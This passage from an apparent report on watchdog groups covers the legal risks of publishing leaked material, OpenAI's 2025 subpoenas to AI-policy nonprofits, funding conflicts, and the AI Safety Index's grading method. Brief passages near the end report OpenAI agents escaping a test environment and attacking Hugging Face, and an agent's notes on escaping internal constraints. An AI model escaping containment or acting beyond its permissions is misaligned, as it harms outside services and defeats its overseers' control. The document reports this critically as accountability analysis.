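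The Supreme Court also left open whether the same rule protects someone who publishes a trade secret. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane from posting Ford's internal documents on his website, although Lane had probably broken the state's trade-secret law. Ford could still seek damages after publication. A group that publishes an AI model's design could face a similar claim, and would find it harder to argue that the material is of public concern than a group that publishes a memo about a skipped safety test.

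Two of the six justices in the *Bartnicki* majority stressed that the tape contained a threat of violence, and without them there would have been no majority. The ruling is not a defence to a defamation claim, doesn't excuse anyone from obeying a court order, and doesn't apply outside the United States.

### The Zyprexa papers

Thousands of patients sued Eli Lilly over weight gain and diabetes that they blamed on Zyprexa, its drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Lilly gave their lawyers a huge collection of internal documents under a protective order. David Egilman, a doctor the lawyers had hired as an expert, could read the documents and had agreed to obey the order. The order allowed him to hand them over if he received a subpoena in another case, but only after he told Lilly and gave it a reasonable chance to object.

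James Gottstein, an Alaska lawyer who fought the forced medication of psychiatric patients, supplied the subpoena. The judge later found that Alex Berenson, a *New York Times* reporter, had suggested Gottstein to Egilman. In early December 2006 Gottstein joined an unrelated guardianship case in Alaska and subpoenaed Egilman to testify on 20 December and bring the documents. Egilman notified Lilly. Gottstein then issued a second subpoena asking for the documents sooner, and neither man told Lilly about it. Egilman began sending files on 12 December, and Gottstein copied them for Berenson and others. On 17 December the *Times* reported that Lilly had for years played down Zyprexa's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. Lilly objected that the documents gave a misleading picture.

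Gottstein argued that Lilly had received notice and failed to act in time. The federal court in Brooklyn ordered him to return the files within days. In February 2007 Judge Jack Weinstein found that Gottstein and Egilman had deliberately evaded the protective order and issued an injunction against them and several people who had received copies. He refused to extend the injunction to websites because the documents had spread too far for an order to work. He criticised Berenson but did not restrain the *Times*, which kept reporting. That September Egilman agreed to pay Lilly $100,000 and admitted breaking the order. Gottstein fought the injunction until he lost his appeal in 2010.

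In January 2009 Lilly agreed to plead guilty to promoting Zyprexa for elderly people with dementia, a use the FDA had not approved, and to pay $1.415 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The plea makes the leaked documents look more important, but it didn't help Gottstein, because a protective order applies no matter how damning the documents are. The government may not have needed the leak, since former Lilly employees had taken evidence to the authorities and prosecutors were investigating the company's marketing by 2004.

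Gottstein and Egilman could have asked Weinstein to unseal the papers. He unsealed many of them in September 2008, at the request of others, almost two years after the *Times* story. If everyone had followed the order, patients and doctors would have waited that long for the information.

### Alexander Nikitin and the Northern Fleet

Alexander Nikitin, a former Soviet naval captain, had inspected the safety of nuclear installations for the defence ministry. In the mid-1990s he helped Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, write a report on radioactive waste from Russia's Northern Fleet. The report described ageing submarines and badly stored nuclear fuel on the Kola Peninsula, near the Norwegian border. The FSB, Russia's security service, raided Bellona's office in Murmansk in October 1995. It arrested Nikitin the following February and accused him of treason through espionage.

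Nikitin spent ten months in detention and, after his release, could not leave St Petersburg without permission. Investigators rewrote the charges several times and relied on secret defence-ministry decrees, some of which the ministry had issued after he did the work. Nikitin was not allowed to read the decrees, which made it hard for his lawyers to argue that he had obeyed them. They argued instead that the Russian constitution did not allow a conviction based on unpublished rules, and showed that the disputed passages on submarine reactors and accidents had already appeared in public sources.

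The trial began in October 1998, but the judge found the charges too vague and sent the case back for more investigation. A second trial ended in acquittal on 29 December 1999. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in April 2000, and in September its highest panel rejected the prosecutors' last attempt to reopen the case, more than four and a half years after the arrest.

Bellona could defend the report because it could trace the information to sources anyone could check, but this defence worked only because a court was willing to consider it. Grigory Pasko, a Russian military journalist who had reported on the navy's dumping of nuclear waste, received a four-year sentence for treason in 2001. Bellona can no longer work in Russia, which declared it an "undesirable" organisation in 2023.

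### Energy Transfer against Greenpeace

Energy Transfer developed the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which drew large protests near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota in 2016 and 2017. The company first sued Greenpeace for racketeering in federal court, but the court dismissed the whole case. A week later, according to Conflict of Laws (2026), the company filed a new suit in state court.

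In March 2025 a jury found Greenpeace at fault for inciting illegal acts during the protests and for publishing false statements about Energy Transfer. It awarded about $667 million, which Judge James Gion later reduced to $345 million. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports that Gion refused a new trial on 2 November 2026. Greenpeace had argued that the jury pool was biased because many local people had bad memories of the protests and the area depends on the energy industry. Gion answered that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and he left the alleged legal errors to the appeal. Greenpeace (2026), which calls the case a SLAPP, said the same day that it would appeal. Energy Transfer maintains that the jury held Greenpeace responsible for harm it caused.

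A group that only compares published documents runs little risk of a claim for inciting trespass. But Greenpeace International, one of the three Greenpeace organisations in the case, was sued even though it says its only involvement was signing an open letter with more than 500 other groups. North Dakota had no anti-SLAPP law that Greenpeace could have used to seek early dismissal of the claims about its statements.

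Greenpeace International, which is based in Amsterdam, sued Energy Transfer there in February 2025, just before the American trial. Its case draws on the EU's 2024 anti-SLAPP directive, which lets people and organisations in the EU recover losses from abusive lawsuits filed outside it. Energy Transfer asked Gion to block the Dutch case. He refused, but in May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court ordered him to issue a "narrowly tailored" injunction. One justice dissented, and Kiowa County Press' *North Dakota Supreme Court orders judge to halt Dutch suit* describes her doubts that the Dutch case threatened the integrity of the American one.

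In August Gion ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim that the North Dakota lawsuit has no legal foundation. He also barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the verdict. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction* points out that the state supreme court's ruling restricts what Greenpeace can argue in Amsterdam but does not end the case there. Greenpeace International can probably still seek compensation for the federal suit that Energy Transfer lost, but that would do little to cover the $345 million.

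### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI subpoenaed critics rather than suing them. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in 2025 as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit. They included the Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the San Francisco Foundation, a charitable funder.

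#### What OpenAI demanded

On 19 August a man brought legal papers to Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma. Johnston was then the Midas Project's only employee. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI sent one 15-page subpoena to him and another to the organisation. OpenAI asked for the names of the group's funders, the amount and date of each donation, and all documents and messages about OpenAI's governance and its plan to change its corporate structure. This material included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, which the group had used for *The OpenAI Files*, and private details of people who had signed an open letter to the company.

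Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, also received subpoenas. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces nine requests that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made public. In several, OpenAI asked whether Musk had helped to found or fund Encode, or had coordinated with it. OpenAI also asked for all of Encode's funding sources, and for all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", while Encode was still trying to get the bill passed. Field adds that OpenAI asked LASST about two other California bills, one on AI safety and one that might have stopped the company's restructuring.

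#### Whether the stated reason fits

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (Fortune, 2025). Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. Kwon gave a similar reason for the Midas Project, which he said had campaigned on Musk's side. He described the word "all" as standard language that lawyers then negotiate down.

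Both groups denied any link to Musk. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that the group had never spoken to him. Johnston said the same of the Midas Project, and added that its public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the year before. Kwon had also called the Midas Project "suddenly newly formed". Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had said Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison", according to Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

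It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask some of these groups about Musk, since Encode had joined the argument in court and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI didn't need every message about SB 53 or a list of every donor to learn about Musk's money, and it could have asked Musk for his own records. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the funding question would be relevant to the lawsuit. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", though he added that Musk was "certainly out to get us", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but its stated reason explains only part of what it asked for.

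#### What it cost the groups

Encode had three full-time staff. Lawyers represented it for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called this the most stressful period of his professional life. He kept the details private until the governor had signed SB 53 to avoid distracting from the bill.

When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. The groups also had to spend time answering the suggestion that Musk was behind them. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), advocates thought the suggestion could damage their credibility. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that people were now discussing the subpoenas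 instead of the restructuring.

#### How the courts responded

Under federal rules, someone who is not a party to a lawsuit can object in writing to a subpoena for documents, usually within 14 days, and then doesn't have to produce them unless a judge orders it. Encode objected. Calvin says OpenAI never replied, but Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges in which Encode's counsel denied having some of the material and refused to supply the rest. Discovery had closed by October 2025, with most of OpenAI's questions to Encode unanswered. Johnston also avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for.

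The judge had let OpenAI investigate Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, but reconsidered in August after "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that the magistrate judge then blocked further discovery on the offer for the time being. The ruling undercut one of OpenAI's nine requests to Encode, the one about the offer, but it didn't decide whether a company may demand a nonprofit's messages about a bill. OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute with a subpoena on 2 October, more than a month after the ruling.

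Musk lost in May 2026 because a jury found that he had sued too late. He announced an appeal. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jury answered only questions about timing. Nothing the nonprofits could have told OpenAI about their donors would have affected the verdict.

### Precautions and where they fail

A group can't be forced to hand over records it doesn't have. It can delete drafts and routine messages on a fixed schedule, and avoid writing down a source's name unless it needs to. But it also needs records to prove that a document is genuine and to defend itself against a defamation claim. Once it receives a subpoena or expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting anything relevant, because destroying evidence can bring penalties worse than those in the original case.

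A small group should have a lawyer before it receives a subpoena, because it will have only 14 days to object. The lawyer should also be ready to represent staff personally, since OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston and Calvin as individuals. Keeping a lawyer available costs money that could pay for research. Free help is harder to arrange against a large AI developer, because many big law firms work for these companies and can't act against a client.

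Insurance can cover the cost of defending a defamation claim, and some policies pay for answering a subpoena. The Midas Project's experience suggests buying insurance before the first major publication. A group has to keep paying premiums even if it never makes a claim. Policies also have limits and usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a small group's policy would not have covered much of the judgment against Greenpeace. Nor would it have protected Gottstein from an injunction.

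Groups should keep source files apart from campaign work, in separate accounts that few people can open. If somebody demands the group's lobbying messages, its lawyer can search those without reading interviews with insiders. This slows everyday work, because campaigners can't check the evidence behind their own claims. A court can still demand the source files, since a subpoena can reach anything the group controls, and giving an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. The group can argue that disclosure would violate its supporters' freedom of association. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in the 1950s, after Alabama demanded the NAACP's membership list, but judges weigh each request separately and may order partial disclosure.

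Written publication standards help a group defend itself against defamation claims. They might require that two people check each factual claim, that the group record a source for every sentence, and that the operator get a chance to reply. Nikitin's lawyers could match the disputed passages to public sources, which helped his defense. These checks take time, and if the group skips one under deadline pressure, the other side can use the group's own rules to argue that it was careless. Even with perfect standards, a group can still be sued over a true statement.

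Anti-SLAPP laws are meant for that situation. In California, a defendant can file a special motion early in the case to show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning, or the judge strikes the claim. Discovery normally stops in the meantime, and a defendant who wins the motion can recover legal fees. The motion can be expensive, and a defendant who loses it usually has to pay that expense.

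Most American states have some kind of anti-SLAPP law, but there is no federal one, and several federal appeals courts won't apply the state versions. A company may therefore be able to avoid these laws by choosing where to sue. Many of them also don't cover subpoenas to outsiders, because they let a defendant strike out a claim, and a group subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit has no claim against it. The Midas Project and Encode therefore had to rely on ordinary objections and had no automatic right to recover the cost of making them.

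## Funding, independence and credibility

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed its critics for the names of their donors because it suspected Elon Musk was backing the critics. The demands went too far, but readers deciding whether to believe a watchdog group should ask who funds it, what it wants and whether it understands the technology.

### Why readers discount a watchdog

A group that wants to slow AI down will look harder for failures than for safeguards that worked. It can limit this bias by stating its policy aims in each report. It can also write its questions before seeing any answers and check every company against the same ones, though readers still won't know which questions it didn't think to ask.

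Donors can influence a group too. Publishing their names and how much they gave lets readers look for conflicts, but doesn't show whether the money changed a conclusion. A group can also refuse money from the industry it monitors, if it can afford to. The Sunshine Project closed for lack of money less than a year after it exposed safety lapses at Texas A&M.

Lack of expertise is easier to fix. A group can hire people from the industry, ask outside specialists to review its work, or limit itself to claims that need little expertise, such as whether a company published a document it promised. An engineer who knew the Brent Spar's pipes might have caught Greenpeace's mistake about the oil. But former industry staff can bring old loyalties or grudges.

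Watchdog groups also have a financial incentive to raise alarms, because a report that finds nothing wrong rarely attracts donations. They can publish how many cases they checked, including those where they found no problems, acknowledge good work, and correct errors as prominently as they published the original claims. These practices don't remove the incentive, but they give readers a record they can use to judge the next warning.

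### How David Lochbaum earned a hearing

David Lochbaum graduated in nuclear engineering in 1979 and spent 17 years in the American nuclear industry. In 1992, while working to raise a plant's power output, he and a colleague found a safety problem with how it stored spent fuel. The plant's owner dismissed the problem and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was slow to act, so they went to Congress. According to the Thornburgh Forum at the University of Pittsburgh, the industry eventually corrected the problem at that plant and at others across the country.

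Lochbaum joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1996 and monitored reactor safety. *David Lochbaum*, the biography on the NRC's website, attributes the move to his frustration with the agency's "complacency". In 2009 he left to teach reactor technology to NRC inspectors, then returned to his old job a year later and stayed until 2018. The NRC probably wouldn't have let him train its inspectors if it had doubted his engineering, though that doesn't mean it agreed with his criticism.

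Several habits made him hard to dismiss. From 2011 he wrote annual reports based largely on the NRC's own inspection records. The first covered 14 "near-misses" in 2010, events that had led the agency to send a special inspection team. The NRC could object to his term "near-miss", but not to the list of events. Each report described cases where the NRC had done well and cases where it had done badly. His posts for the Union of Concerned Scientists also mixed praise with criticism. In December 2015 he called a change to the licensing of reactor operators a "commendable effort".

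Lochbaum also disagreed with people on his own side. In 2015 he dismissed activists' fears about a new, longer-lasting fuel at the Perry plant in Ohio, which prompted a pro-nuclear podcaster to invite him on (Atomic Insights, *Atomic Show #237*). But he disagreed openly with the industry too. When the American Nuclear Society's magazine interviewed him, at its advisory committee's suggestion, he said the world could survive without nuclear power (Michal, in *David Lochbaum*).

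AI groups can only partly copy these habits. Lochbaum could read official inspection reports on every American reactor, good and bad, but no public body inspects AI developers this way. A group can still credit a company for keeping a promise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's 2025 restructuring agreement, acknowledges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control by adding an independent director about six weeks before the deadline. It then argues that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

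### What the AI groups disclose

In late 2024 the Midas Project told potential donors that its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only full-time employee and that it had about $50,000 in cash and pending grants. It still had one employee in August 2025. Johnston, who had previously campaigned for animal welfare, wrote that some institutions hesitated to fund adversarial work because of the legal and reputational risk. He also admitted that the group's first campaign had a weak record.

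The Midas Project's largest institutional grant at the time was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early investment round in Anthropic. The group refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders, but this rule doesn't mention investors. The grant was small, but readers of the group's complaints about OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, should know about it.

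METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. It relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The institute grades AI companies, and in early 2026 it also announced a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI safety rules.

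Specialists move between developers and the groups that examine them. Of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which is now assessing OpenAI. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic before becoming METR's technical contact at OpenAI (Korbak and colleagues). Paul Christiano, who became an OpenAI director in September, had worked at the company before founding the organisation from which METR grew.

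Reviewers who have worked at AI companies know what to ask for, as Lochbaum did, but they may find it hard to accuse former colleagues or possible future employers. An evaluator can disclose each reviewer's past employers and shareholdings, and keep reviewers from assessing a company they recently left. It can't exclude everyone with a connection to the industry, because too few people understand the work.

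### The charge of serving a rival or an ideology

Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, makes the most specific accusation about money. Bass (2026) alleges that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and is the main funder of a network that includes METR. He argues that METR can't assess Anthropic independently because the network would lose its funding if the company failed.

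Others say the groups share an ideology, by which they usually mean effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could destroy humanity. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a student newspaper's investigation, alleges a planned campaign to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares safety experts to the people it accuses of running online censorship. It also cites the METR chief executive's support for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR read a transcript correctly.

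Senior Trump officials have attacked effective altruism too. The administration opposes new AI regulation, and Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation use such attacks to discredit wider public concern about AI. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, describe a related effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

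Williams (2026) criticizes effective altruism from the other direction in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them.

Part of the charge is true. Some of the biggest donors to AI safety invested early in Anthropic, and the field's researchers often know one another. Amodei was a key early figure in the movement, although he now denies any link, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

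Several of the groups have criticised Anthropic, which they would be unlikely to do if they were serving it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from a public assessment. The Midas Project noticed in March 2025 that Anthropic had taken its White House safety commitments off its website. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that in October Amodei was publicly answering criticism from Encode's Nathan Calvin. Mild criticism can benefit a company by making it look well scrutinised, but these complaints were not trivial.

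Evidence that a sceptic can check is a better reply to the charge of ideology than criticising Anthropic. The posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki are one example, since they exist regardless of what the researchers who found them believed about extinction. Criticising Anthropic doesn't answer the charge, because someone who expects AI to be dangerous may be too quick to believe the worst of every developer.

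#### Industry-funded advocacy

The same questions apply to groups funded by industry. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its nonprofit arm ran ads urging lawmakers to set standards that let American companies win, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The committee has to name its donors, but a nonprofit of this kind generally doesn't. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. These funders have a more direct financial interest in the rules than most of the Midas Project's donors do. The groups they fund may still be right, but readers should ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the funder.

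Company grants can also go to critics. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that PICO California, a member of a coalition that criticises OpenAI's structure, was to receive $450,000. PICO California said the money came with no special limits on advocacy and that it would stay in the coalition. It will be hard for outsiders to tell whether the group becomes more cautious when the grant runs out.

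### How the AI Safety Index reaches its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give an indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

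| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

One passage in the report gives OpenAI a C+ instead of a C, but its score of 2.28 is below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute rounded the other scores down. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but the institute has since added two indicators and a new grader, so missing a C+ by 0.02 is poor evidence that the company became less safe.

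Six of the graders are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The seventh is Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, but Revanur has at least an apparent one, particularly since the panel criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53. Two of the indicators also partly measure cooperation with the institute, because companies can earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

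The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but weeks after it stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The grade reflected which tests and outside reviews OpenAI had disclosed, and these were a poor guide to whether the test environment would contain the agents.

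Nobody outside the institute can measure how much the graders disagreed, because it keeps individual grades confidential. Experts can disagree a great deal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three clinicians rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. Averaging more graders helps, according to a standard formula:

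*reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the reliability of a single grader. With *r* at 0.27, three graders together have a reliability of about 0.53, and seven have about 0.72. The Index panel may agree more than the clinicians did, since the gap between a company with a detailed safety framework and one with none is easy to see. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral would probably remain even with considerable disagreement among graders, but the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningless. The institute could publish the range of grades in each area without naming who gave them.

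SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, uses a more transparent method. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria with fixed weights, so readers can see how each criterion affects the total. Choosing the weights still takes judgement, and a good framework doesn't prove that a company behaves well. The Index borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence on frameworks, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

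### Claims about AI developers and their outcomes

The table covers nine prominent claims from 2025 and 2026, with their status on 5 December 2026.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Company's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Midas Project: Anthropic removed its White House commitments from its website | Changes to the page | It remained committed and would cite them more clearly | Confirmed |
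| May 2025, Midas Project: xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety policy | A promise in xAI's draft | No public explanation at the time | Confirmed; xAI published the policy in August |
| Autumn 2025, AI Lab Watch: xAI broke that policy with Grok Code Fast 1 | The policy and the release | None widely reported | The Information agreed after reviewing company documents; no official ruling |
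| February 2026, Midas Project: OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards | The framework and the system card | The group misread wording that OpenAI called "ambiguous" | Disputed |
| July 2026, Future of Life Institute: four developers weakened promises to pause | Earlier and later frameworks | Some tied a pause to competitors' conduct | Confirmed as to the wording |
| July 2026, Midas Project and Encode: the model behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to reach OpenAI's "critical" level | OpenAI's definition and its account of the attack | No direct answer | Unresolved |
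| September 2026, four researchers: agents on a German wiki were probably OpenAI's | Posts, names and visitor logs | OpenAI confirmed it | Confirmed |
| September 2026, Midas Project: OpenAI broke SB 53 by omitting risk tiers | The framework and three system cards | "Confident" that it complied | Tiers missing from the cards; violation unresolved |
| November 2026, METR: Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold | Internal data, mostly redacted | Anthropic judged that they had not | Unresolved |

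All four confirmed claims concern something outsiders could see, such as a missing page or a wiki post. The others mostly depend on what a rule means or on evidence inside the company.

The wording matters for the claim about risk tiers, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser than news reports suggested. It commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". This weakens the Midas Project's case on manipulation, but its case on loss of control is stronger because the framework sets out three tiers and states that OpenAI currently estimates this risk. OpenAI would still have to explain why its system cards don't show the result.

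No authority has publicly ruled on any of the nine claims. State attorneys general have pursued the Hugging Face attack on other grounds. In August, they warned OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and other laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). They cited reports of earlier warning signs, including notes in which an AI agent explained how agents could escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

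Outsiders have not shown any of the nine claims to be false, but that is weak evidence that the groups are accurate. Even if a quarter of the groups' claims were wrong, four chosen at random would all be correct nearly a third of the time. The four claims found correct here were also the easiest to check, and a table of prominent claims can leave out mistakes that a group quietly dropped. Readers have reason to trust these groups on what a public document contains or omits, but the record is too short to show how often they are right about what happens inside a company. A group could help readers judge its accuracy by keeping a public list of every claim it has made, with the company's answer and any correction.
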